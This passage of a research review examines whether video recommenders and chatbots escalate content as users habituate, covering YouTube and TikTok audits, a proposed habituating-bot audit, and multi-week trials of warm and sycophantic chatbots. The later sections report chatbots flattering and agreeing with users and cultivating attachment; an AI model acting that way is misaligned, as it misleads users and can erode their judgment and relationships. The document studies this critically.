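Facebook's researchers then ran an experiment on a large video recommender. They demoted videos with borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allow, for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. These users saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2 percent.

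If heavy viewers had come to like borderline videos more and more, as in the model, showing them fewer should have lowered engagement. The viewers may instead have grown tired of these videos, which would fit habituation. Or the videos may have drawn quick attention and high scores while displacing others that would have kept people watching for longer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't test whether viewers' response to borderline videos had faded or whether it recovered later.

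The ranking had been supplying more racy content than was good for engagement, so a company that cared only about engagement would have had a reason to reduce it. This counts against the idea that racier content reliably restores a tired viewer's response. However, the researchers only tested reducing it, and did not test whether even racier content would also have raised engagement.

### Looking for fatigue in viewing logs

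In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyzed two sets of short-video viewing records, one from 10,000 volunteers and one from 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou. They used an economic theory of addiction in which past consumption builds up a stock that makes further consumption more attractive (reinforcement) but can also produce tolerance.

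For each video, Xu and colleagues fit the equation

preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is a discounted total of the time spent on earlier videos in the same session. A positive w means that earlier viewing makes the current video more rewarding. They found a positive w in both datasets. They also report that preference rose to a peak, after 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 minutes in the other, and then declined as users became tired.

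The positive w is evidence of reinforcement, but the evidence of tolerance is weaker. The only term that can reduce preference, −½bC², depends on the current video alone. The discounting cuts a video's weight by 90 percent with each further step, so T reflects little more than a single video. Preference also tends to rise automatically with watch time, because Xu and colleagues calculate it partly from the share of a video that the person watched. The equation restarts with each session and has no measure of intensity, so it can't show whether someone who has watched for weeks needs stronger videos.

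Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to imitate the viewers and simulated a more varied feed, which mixed categories and promoted less popular videos. The peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 minutes, which they interpret as a reduction in addictive viewing. This result is surprising, since Redden found that variety usually makes people consume more. The simulated viewers may have lost interest because the less popular videos were worse.

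Xu and colleagues propose that platforms protect teenagers by making their feeds more varied. They add that platforms could use the same model to schedule videos for adults so that they stay for the long term without burning out. That schedule would use variety or rest to keep engagement high.

### A sleep reminder that changed later recommendations

A recommender can't learn how people respond to material it never shows. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how a brief outside intervention may change what a recommender learns. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these clips slightly higher for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in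 their feed.

The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. In a sample of 200,000 people, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the group with the boost than in the comparison group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Only 18 percent of the boost group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the comparison group. If the whole difference came from the people the boost reached, their late-night use almost doubled. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use in the boost group was still 3.6 percent higher.

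Luo and colleagues think the campaign corrected a mistake in the recommender. The recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have liked them, so it had little evidence of their interest. The reminders provided that evidence, and the recommender then changed what it showed. Videos about games rose from 3.9 to about 4.1 percent of recommendations, a relative gain of almost 4 percent, while videos about books lost 2.4 percent of their share. Topics that celebrity fans had already tended to watch gained the most.

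They argue that novelty can't explain this, because a novelty effect should have centered on the reminder clips and disappeared when the campaign ended. The persistence is hard to explain otherwise, but the shift in topics is less conclusive. The shift was already visible during the campaign week, and the recommender uses the time of day, so people who stay up later may see more gaming videos even if the system has learned nothing new about them.

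If Luo and colleagues are right, a system may not need to search systematically for stronger material. A short campaign, even one with the opposite purpose, can reveal a response that the system then exploits for weeks. But the researchers sorted videos by topic, not intensity, so their data can't show whether the games videos were more exciting than the ones they replaced.

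## Audits of whether video recommendations grow more extreme

The best-known claim that a platform escalates what it shows people comes from a newspaper essay, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (Tufekci, 2018). Tufekci reported that after she watched several Donald Trump rallies for an article, YouTube began to recommend white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders on a second account, the recommendations moved towards left-wing conspiracy theories. She also found that videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She wrote that the algorithm appeared to "constantly up the stakes", and called the result a rabbit hole.

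Tufekci compared YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food. As customers' tastes adjust, they want more sugar and fat, and the restaurant provides it. This is the argument for escalation through habituation, but she also offered explanations that don't involve habituation. People may be drawn to incendiary material in general, or curiosity may make them dig deeper into a subject. Her evidence was mostly her own browsing, along with an investigation by the Wall Street Journal and the work of Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer.

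### Early support from comments

A year later, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) published the first large audit, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments, and compared ordinary media channels with three political communities. The mildest, the "Intellectual Dark Web", is a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas without embracing them, and the "Alt-right" promotes them openly.

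People who at first commented only on channels in the two milder communities consistently later commented on Alt-right channels, where they made up a significant share of commenters. Commenters on ordinary media channels made this move much less often. The comments show that people migrated, but not why. Someone who moves to harsher channels over several years may have grown bored with the milder ones or more interested in the politics. People also commented unusually often on Alt-right videos, leaving nearly one comment for every five views in 2018. Viewers therefore leave more comments after moving to extreme channels than before, which could make the migration look larger than it was.

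Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also gathered more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated someone following them. Alt-lite channels were easy to reach from Intellectual Dark Web channels. Alt-right videos were reachable only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations. The recommendations weren't personalized, so the simulation couldn't show how YouTube responds to a particular person's viewing.

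### What YouTube changed in 2019

By then YouTube had begun to change its system. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as videos claiming that the earth is flat. It said this would affect less than one percent of the content on the site. In *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published that December, YouTube said it had made more than 30 such changes and that Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching these videos when recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

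Outside researchers can't rerun the older system, so later audits can't settle whether Tufekci was right about the YouTube of 2018.

The January announcement also describes a plainer case of fading interest, in which viewers complained about endless cookie videos after watching one recipe for snickerdoodles. YouTube responded by drawing recommendations from a wider set of topics.

### Bots that copy real viewers

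If a man who watches far-right videos gets far-right recommendations, the recommender may be pushing him or merely following him. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what he would have watched otherwise. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, developed a method for this. It works in five steps:

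1. The researchers take a real person's record of 120 YouTube videos in a row.
2. Four bots, each logged in to a Google account, watch the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube has the same evidence about all four.
3. One bot, the control, goes on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
4. The other three choose their next 60 videos by a fixed rule. One always takes the top "up next" recommendation, one picks at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
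5. The researchers score the political leaning of each video's channel and subtract each rule-following bot's score from the control's.

A positive difference means that the real person watched more partisan videos than YouTube's recommendations alone would have supplied.

The records came from 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen tracked from October 2021 to December 2022. Only 4,583 of them had watched the 140 or more YouTube videos that the method required. From this group Hosseinmardi and colleagues selected 125 viewing histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with varying amounts of far-right material. They deliberately chose many far-right histories, which made up only about one percent of the total.

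On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the controls. The gap was small for centrists and largest for people who watched the most far-right videos. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate. An experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

The gap also stayed the same over the 60 videos, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues take as a sign that viewing did not become more extreme over time. This is weaker evidence against escalation than it may seem, because the gap would also have stayed the same if the person's choices and the recommendations had become more extreme at the same rate. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the preferences that the control bot copied, since those preferences came from the panelists' real YouTube use.

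The method helps explain one pattern that looks like escalation. People who watch several far-right videos in quick succession tend to watch more partisan material afterwards. If YouTube were overreacting to these bursts, bots with the same burst in their history should have received more partisan recommendations too. Instead, the real viewers watched more partisan material than the bots did, so the burst seems to reflect a change in the person's interests.

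A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube stops acting on old preferences. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's history. After roughly 30 moderate videos, the sidebar looked like that of someone who had never watched far-right material. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. It changed even more slowly if the bot had first watched 120 far-right videos.

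Recommendations could still escalate despite this short memory, because the gradual escalation described earlier depends on recent evidence about each person, which YouTube's sidebar appears to use.

### Accounts that always accept the next video

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, found some drift towards extremes. They ran a sock puppet audit, in which automated accounts imitate users and record what a platform shows them. Each of 100,000 accounts watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. The accounts then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 videos.

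The researchers scored each video by the people who had shared it on Twitter, using the formula

slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

where R and L are the numbers of prominent right-wing and left-wing accounts that those people followed. If they followed 30 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones, for example, the video would score 0.5. The scale runs from −1 to 1.

Along the trail, the average slant of videos from an account's own side moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts. The three more moderate groups showed no such change. Haroon and colleagues describe the shifts as statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

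Very-right accounts received 37 percent more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at the start. But the increase was about 70 percent after the first recommendation, so it had shrunk by the end. If the system had escalated step by step, the increase would have grown along the trail.

The better evidence of drift comes from a list of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These channels supplied 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth, although none of them had appeared in the accounts' training. The share then declined, perhaps because later recommendations came from more obscure channels that weren't on the list. The list includes socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon, so a recommendation from it isn't necessarily more extreme than the video before.

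About 36 percent of the accounts encountered at least one of these channels, which could happen without escalation. If a constant 2 percent of recommendations came from such channels, about a third of accounts would encounter at least one within 20 videos.

Both results can be true because Haroon and colleagues compare the end of a trail with its beginning, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare recommendations with a real person's choices. Suppose someone would choose videos with a slant of 0.9 on her own. Recommendations that rise from 0.77 to 0.79 are becoming more extreme, but they are still milder than what she would have picked. The accounts also had different histories. The sock puppets watched 100 political videos in a row from one side, which few people do.

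### Experiments with rising extremity

Neither audit shows how recommendations affect viewers. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 participants, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They distinguish a filter bubble, in which people get more videos like those they have already watched, from a rabbit hole, in which the videos become more extreme over time.

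The first three experiments tested filter bubbles. Participants watched an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, for up to five videos in all. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the last video, while for others the four were evenly split. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations hardly affected opinions. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

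Slanted recommendations changed watch time more than they changed opinions, though not consistently. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer when recommendations were slanted. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes earlier. The effect on watch time matters for escalation because a system rewarded for watch time learns from how long people watch, even if their opinions don't change.

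In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the rabbit-hole effect directly by randomly assigning 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences stayed equally extreme throughout, and others became more extreme. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect on opinions among liberals, moderates or conservatives.

Of these studies, the one by Liu and colleagues comes closest to an experiment on escalation, but it measured persuasion. Someone can lose interest in mild videos about the minimum wage, and regain it when the videos become more heated, without changing her view of the minimum wage. A test of habituation would need to measure whether people lose interest sooner when the extremity stays constant than when it increases. The participants also saw only a few videos in one sitting, and Liu and colleagues say that they can't rule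 out effects of months of exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group.

They also analyzed transcripts of videos that YouTube actually recommended and found no rise in extremity. The videos recommended after extreme ones were slightly more moderate, possibly because extreme videos are rare and most alternatives are milder. The recommendations were not personalized, so this analysis doesn't show what YouTube recommends to someone with a long viewing history.

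### Short videos on YouTube and TikTok

Short-video feeds might seem more likely to escalate because they advance automatically and leave the viewer fewer choices. Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, followed chains of 50 recommendations from videos about the South China Sea dispute, Taiwan's 2024 election and general subjects. Their bots watched each video for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute. The dataset contained 685,842 videos.

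The recommendations shifted from political topics to entertainment almost immediately. Relevance to the opening video fell nearly to zero at the first recommendation, however long the bots watched. In chains that began with videos about the South China Sea, joyful videos became more common and angry ones less common. Views and likes also jumped at the first recommendation and then mostly leveled off.

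A feed can be joyful and still be highly stimulating, so the move away from anger doesn't prove that intensity fell. But the early jump in popularity suggests that the system starts with its most appealing material and keeps supplying it. The labels for emotional tone are also rough, since the language model that assigned them matched human labels only 62 and 72 percent of the time on two test sets of conversations and comments.

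Every chain in the audit began in a fresh browser with no login or viewing history. The audit therefore shows what YouTube recommends to a viewer it knows nothing about, for whom popular entertainment is a sensible guess. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, used similar blank accounts and compared still images from 11,000 videos. Recommendations varied more when the opening video was about the South China Sea than when it was about a general subject. This again shows a change of topic but does not measure intensity.

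For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) gave their accounts interests and followed them for up to 16 days. They used a language model to check whether each video matched the simulated user's interests. If it did, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account skipped it after a second or two. The 68 accounts encountered more than 80,000 videos.

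One group had 32 accounts, eight for each of four polarizing topics. Each account began by watching 25 videos on its topic and from then on also responded to cooking videos whenever they appeared. The table shows how many videos on each topic TikTok then served to that topic's eight accounts.

| Topic | Videos on the topic | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
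| Vaccines | 126 | Cooking took over near the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | Cooking led after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics and cooking kept a steady balance |

Accounts that responded to only one side of US politics mostly got videos from that side, and the proportion didn't drift. Four other accounts responded to both sides. Their feeds already favored left-leaning videos and moved slightly further left, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means only left-leaning videos and 1 means only right-leaning ones. Pecher and colleagues caution that US events at the time may explain the shift.

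TikTok thus steered most of these accounts away from polarizing topics, but the researchers had set the accounts to like every cooking video, which gave TikTok something else to recommend. A person who cares about vaccines and never watches cooking videos might get a different feed.

### Why extremity is a poor measure of intensity

The scores in the two large YouTube audits measure politics but not intensity. The two are separate, since a soft-spoken lecture in favor of a white ethnostate may be dull, and a video of a man screaming at a referee can be intense with no political content. Haroon and colleagues would give a calm video and a furious one the same slant if the same people shared both. Hosseinmardi and colleagues give every video on a channel the same score, so a host who grew angrier every month would appear not to have changed.

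Counting the videos on a topic also doesn't show whether a feed is escalating. TikTok showed about 640 political videos to each of the eight accounts that followed politics, so their feeds were narrow but not necessarily escalating. A feed that moves from politics to entertainment could still escalate if it showed increasingly dangerous stunts.

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, studied real viewers with a measure closer to intensity. They surveyed 1,100 American adults twice, a year apart, and obtained their YouTube histories for the year between. The surveys asked how willing people were to support illegal or violent action for their views on subjects such as abortion or immigration. They also counted words that express anger or grievance in the titles and transcripts of the videos people had watched.

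Fifty-two people with enough viewing data had become clearly more extreme. Over the whole year, the videos they watched contained about 7 percent more anger and 13 percent more grievance than those watched by 286 people whose views had stayed about the same. But between the first and last quarters of the year, anger in the first group's videos fell by roughly 30 percent and grievance by at least 20 percent. Both should have risen if these people had needed ever stronger material. Anger rose by 11 percent in the other group's videos.

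The decline is evidence against steady escalation in this group, but the group is small and the measure is an average over everything they watched. A man who starts watching a lot of gaming videos will lower his average even if the political videos he watches are getting angrier. Counting words also misses tone of voice and images.

Chandio and Nithyanand found one sign of a feedback loop between viewers and creators. Changes in what channels produced mostly came before changes in what people watched, but for anger, the viewing of people who became more extreme also predicted what the channels produced next. This fits the idea that creators may raise the intensity in response to their audience even if the recommender does not, although viewers' growing interest would explain it as well as boredom would.

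### Bots do not get bored

The argument for escalation starts from the premise that viewers' responses fade. In nearly all of these audits, the viewer is a program with fixed instructions, so its responses don't fade. The table shows what each system could learn from.

| Audit | Response that reached the platform |
|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues | 30 seconds of every training video, then acceptance of every "up next" recommendation |
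| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Half of a real person's watch time while copying that person |
| Cakmak and colleagues | The same watch time for every video in a chain |
| Pecher and colleagues | A full view, a like and a bookmark for every matching video |

Suppose a person watches nine out of ten political videos to the end in her first week but only five out of ten in her third. The platform now has a reason to try something else, such as a new topic or a more heated video. The TikTok bots, however, finished every matching video on the last day, just as they had on the first. A steady mix is the right choice for a user who never tires, so a system that keeps serving one to such a user gives little evidence of how it would treat someone who does tire.

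The bots used by Hosseinmardi and colleagues are a partial exception. If a person had begun to click away from certain videos sooner, the bots copied this in shortened form. But the researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days and capped the pauses between videos at 20 minutes, which left almost none of the rest that lets habituation fade.

A bot could still detect some kinds of escalation. A recommender trained on millions of people may have learned that those who have watched 50 mild videos on a topic respond best to a stronger one. It could then recommend the stronger video to any account with that history, including a bot that never shows boredom. The audits are therefore reasonable evidence against the simplest version of Tufekci's claim, that YouTube steers viewers toward steadily more extreme videos whatever they do. They provide much less evidence about a system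 that escalates only when a person's interest drops.

If a bot's recommendations grew more extreme, the cause would also be hard to identify, because the most vocal users may push extreme videos up the rankings even if no one is bored with milder ones.

### An audit that could detect escalation

A better audit would use bots programmed to habituate as real viewers do. Researchers could first record how volunteers' watch time falls as they see more videos of one kind, what restores it, and how much it recovers after a few days away. Without these data, the audit would show only how a platform responds to invented viewing behavior.

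The researchers could then build several kinds of bot with the same starting history. All would prefer videos somewhat more intense than a reference level and lose interest in anything much milder or much more intense. The steady bots' level would stay fixed, while the adapting bots' level would drift towards whatever they had just watched, as an adaptation level does. A third set would get bored with each kind of video separately and recover interest after a rest from it. The steady bots are essential because the platform would learn to serve more intense videos to any bot that liked intensity, even one that did not habituate.

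| If the platform | Feed of steady bots | Feed of adapting bots | Feed of bots that tire of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows each user's best recent response | level intensity | rising intensity | rotating kinds, level intensity |
| answers boredom only with variety | level intensity | more kinds, level intensity | more kinds, level intensity |
| pushes everyone towards stronger videos | rising intensity | rising intensity | rising intensity |

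Researchers would need to score every video for intensity, separately from topic and political slant. Raters could watch pairs of videos on the same subject and judge which was more shocking, angry or exciting. The bots would have to run at a human pace for several weeks, with days off. Researchers would also need many copies of each bot, since YouTube gives different recommendations even to accounts with identical histories.

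Real viewers would also have to take part. The researchers could hold the intensity of some volunteers' feeds constant, which is the test for habituation described earlier, and leave the other volunteers' feeds alone. If habituation is driving the escalation, watch time in the ordinary feeds should drop before the stronger videos arrive, because seeing stronger videos first may make milder ones seem dull.

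## Trials of chatbot users over several weeks

People in the laboratory experiments tired of songs, stickers and erotic films, but those experiments did not test compliments from a machine. Several research teams have since had people talk to chatbots for weeks and answer questions along the way. These trials can show whether a chatbot's warmth and agreement lose their appeal with repetition. That loss of appeal is the first step in the argument for escalation by conversational assistants.

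### What a single conversation shows

People tend to like a flattering chatbot when they first use it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. They still trusted and preferred the sycophantic model.

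In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to return to it for similar advice.

A user who says after one conversation that she would return has experienced the chatbot's flattery only once. Her prediction doesn't show whether she will return or how she will feel in the fourth week.

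### Five strengths of warmth

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the most informative trial on this question (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They recruited 2,028 British adults whose mix of age, gender and race matched the census. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91 percent reached the last session.

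Each person talked to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The versions differed in relationship-seeking, which is behavior that builds a bond with the user, such as humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest.

Kirk and colleagues set the strength of this behavior with a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add at one layer, so that the model continues from

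A + λv

instead of from A, where A is the original list, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. To find v, the researchers used about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. They adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The five doses in the trial were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model as it was.

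The trial used steering because users can talk a model out of a written instruction to be warm, though an instruction would have been simpler. In a test where simulated users asked the chatbot to change its style midway through a conversation, models with only a written instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people also confirmed that replies felt steadily warmer as the steering got stronger, and that they stayed coherent.

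Kirk and colleagues also randomized whether participants discussed emotional and personal topics or debated British policy, and whether the chatbot had notes on their earlier conversations or started afresh each day. Half of the participants got each option. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

### How the appeal faded

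After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. In the first session, people with the relationship-seeking versions (doses of 0.5 and 1) rated their chatbot 11 points more engaging than people with the relationship-avoiding versions (−0.5 and −1) did. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

Less than half of the change came from people tiring of warmth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose slightly more, by 0.19 points per session. If both trends continued linearly, the warm versions' advantage would disappear about 11 sessions later. But fading responses usually level off, so some of the advantage might last.

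A moving adaptation level would explain both trends. If people arrive used to the warmth of an ordinary chatbot, their ratings of warmer ones should fall and their ratings of colder ones should rise, as they did. But two unrelated processes could produce the same result, with people tiring of the warm chatbot and growing fond of the cold one through mere exposure. The distinction matters for escalation because a moving adaptation level implies that making the chatbot warmer still would restore some of its appeal.

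Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, were no higher for the warm versions than for the cold ones, and this did not change over the month. This makes it less likely that participants were getting bored with the study and rating everything lower. It also fits the earlier suggestion that useful things keep their value better than pleasant ones.

Emotional topics also lost their appeal, which bears on whether a chatbot could increase engagement through drama. In the first session, people found emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging than political ones. This advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session, and at that rate emotional conversations would have been about 1.6 points less engaging than political ones by the end of the month. They also became less helpful over time. Participants could choose from 25 topics, so repeating the same topic probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

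If the decline is habituation, the ratings should recover after a rest. The trial left weekends free, so a regular rise in ratings on Mondays would be a sign of recovery. A stronger test would stop the conversations for two weeks and then resume them at the same dose.

### Wanting and liking over the month

Kirk and colleagues designed the trial around the distinction between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. They measured liking by the ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, the sadness people reported each Friday that the week's conversations were over.

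Separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose with every version, by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster at higher doses. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may reflect the coming loss more than a craving that had been growing all month.

People who had used the warm versions also scored 5.8 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in the future, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. Among people who had only a single session, the dose made no significant difference to these intentions. This comparison is slightly biased in favor of repeated exposure, because the single-session group answered after a month without the chatbot, when any effect could have worn off.

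Kirk and colleagues also looked for a behavioral sign of attachment. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay to say goodbye, for no extra pay. Forty-four percent stayed. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. Politeness probably explains some of the goodbyes, since many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

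People's sense of being understood by the chatbot fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and by more with warmer versions. This decline suggests that the relationship differed from a good friendship, in which attachment can deepen while the excitement fades.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
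| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23 percent whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. This figure needs caution because people were grouped only by whether each score rose or fell, regardless of how much. A man whose liking slips from 70 to 69 while his sadness at the thought of losing the chatbot rises from 40 to 41 is counted with someone who comes to dislike the chatbot and dreads losing it. The table also covers everyone in the trial, including people who had the cold versions.

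Wanting rose for 68 percent of participants and liking fell for 41 percent. If the two changes were unrelated, 28 percent of participants would have shown both, and slightly fewer did. Liking and wanting therefore tended to move together. At the end, 59 percent of participants liked their chatbot more than they had at the start.

The comparison between versions is better evidence than the overall figure. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more and like it less. For warm, emotional conversations compared with cold, political ones, it was about one additional person for every 11. Warmth seems to make this pattern somewhat more common, but most users of a warm chatbot don't show it.

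The wanting continued, but after four weeks the dose had no detectable effect on a combined measure of well-being, depression and anxiety, or on a measure of loneliness and social connection. Warm versions improved people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

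### The most appealing dose

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5. At a dose of 1, people liked the chatbot less and felt less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims a childhood or shows too much emotion may put people off in a similar way.

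Chatbots on the market have been moving towards the most appealing dose, 0.5. The researchers gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and another model scored the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores rose by 0.95 points per year. The median 2025 model was about as warm as the researchers' own model at a dose of 0.28. By a rough conversion between the two scales, the gap between 0.28 and 0.5 is about half a point, which would take around seven months to close at that pace.

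Warmth has increased from one generation of models to the next, but the trend doesn't show why. Developers may have been approaching a level that users had always preferred, in which case warmth should stop rising near 0.5. Or users may have got used to each generation and wanted the next to be warmer, in which case the level they prefer would keep rising. Repeating the trial with new participants every year or two could distinguish between these two explanations. Changes in developers' tastes could also explain the trend, without any response to users.

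### Three weeks of agreement

Relationship-seeking is mostly a matter of style, but a chatbot can also please its users by telling them that they are right. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of agreement over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot that supported their views, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, a challenging one that pointed out flaws in their reasoning, or no chatbot. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o, with identical instructions on tone.

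Participants who used a chatbot had 12 conversations, each about a personal matter chosen from 16 topics. The researchers picked situations in which the user was considering or had already done something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. An adviser who always agrees could do real harm in such cases. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

On average, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used the neutral one. The feeling of being understood grew slightly over the three weeks with both chatbots, so flattery can't be the only cause, but it grew faster with the sycophantic one. The other ratings stayed flat or declined slightly.

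The clearest sign of a changing standard was that participants with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot. They didn't spend less time with others or report feeling significantly less understood by them. One would expect these results if the chatbot had raised the standard by which they judged human company.

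Ibrahim and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The lower satisfaction was linked to how closely the chatbot matched the people in participants' lives in making them feel understood, but not to how understood the chatbot made them feel without that comparison. This analysis can't show which caused which, since disappointment with friends might also make a chatbot seem more understanding. The difference is also small, and the measure was exploratory.

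### Why the two trials differ

Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a warm chatbot faded, while Ibrahim and colleagues found that it faded little and that one rating rose. The two trials differed in many ways.

| | Kirk and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Warmth of style | Agreement with the user |
| Main comparison | Warm versions against cold ones | A sycophantic version against a neutral one |
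| Schedule | 20 conversations, every weekday for four weeks | 12 conversations in three weeks |
| Topics | 25 emotional or 25 political | 16 personal |
| Memory | For half of the participants | None |
| Ratings after each conversation | Likeable, engaging, helpful | Feeling understood, helpfulness, mood, certainty |

Differences in the length of the trials and the questions asked may explain some of the disagreement. At the rate Kirk and colleagues measured, a rating would fall by about 2 points out of 100 over 12 sessions. On a seven-point scale that is roughly a tenth of a point, which would look like a flat line or a slight decline. Ibrahim and colleagues did not focus on how engaging the chatbot was, the rating whose decline Kirk and colleagues highlight. The trials hardly conflict on helpfulness.

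The conflict over feeling understood is harder to dismiss, because the feeling grew in one trial and declined in the other. Memory is a poor explanation for the difference, since no chatbot had memory in the trial where the feeling grew, and in the other trial memory made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot.

The schedule may matter more. Participants in the American trial had fewer sessions per week, and more rest between sessions slows habituation and helps a response recover. The kind of conversation may also have contributed. Half of the British participants debated policy with a chatbot that always argued for the proposal, which was unlikely to make them feel understood.

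Users may also get used to a chatbot's agreement more slowly than to its style. Both trials offered enough topics for a new one at every session, but a chatbot's jokes and expressions of feeling can become familiar even when the topic changes. Agreement is always about what is being discussed, so users might have a separate adaptation level for each reassurance but a single one for all displays of warmth.

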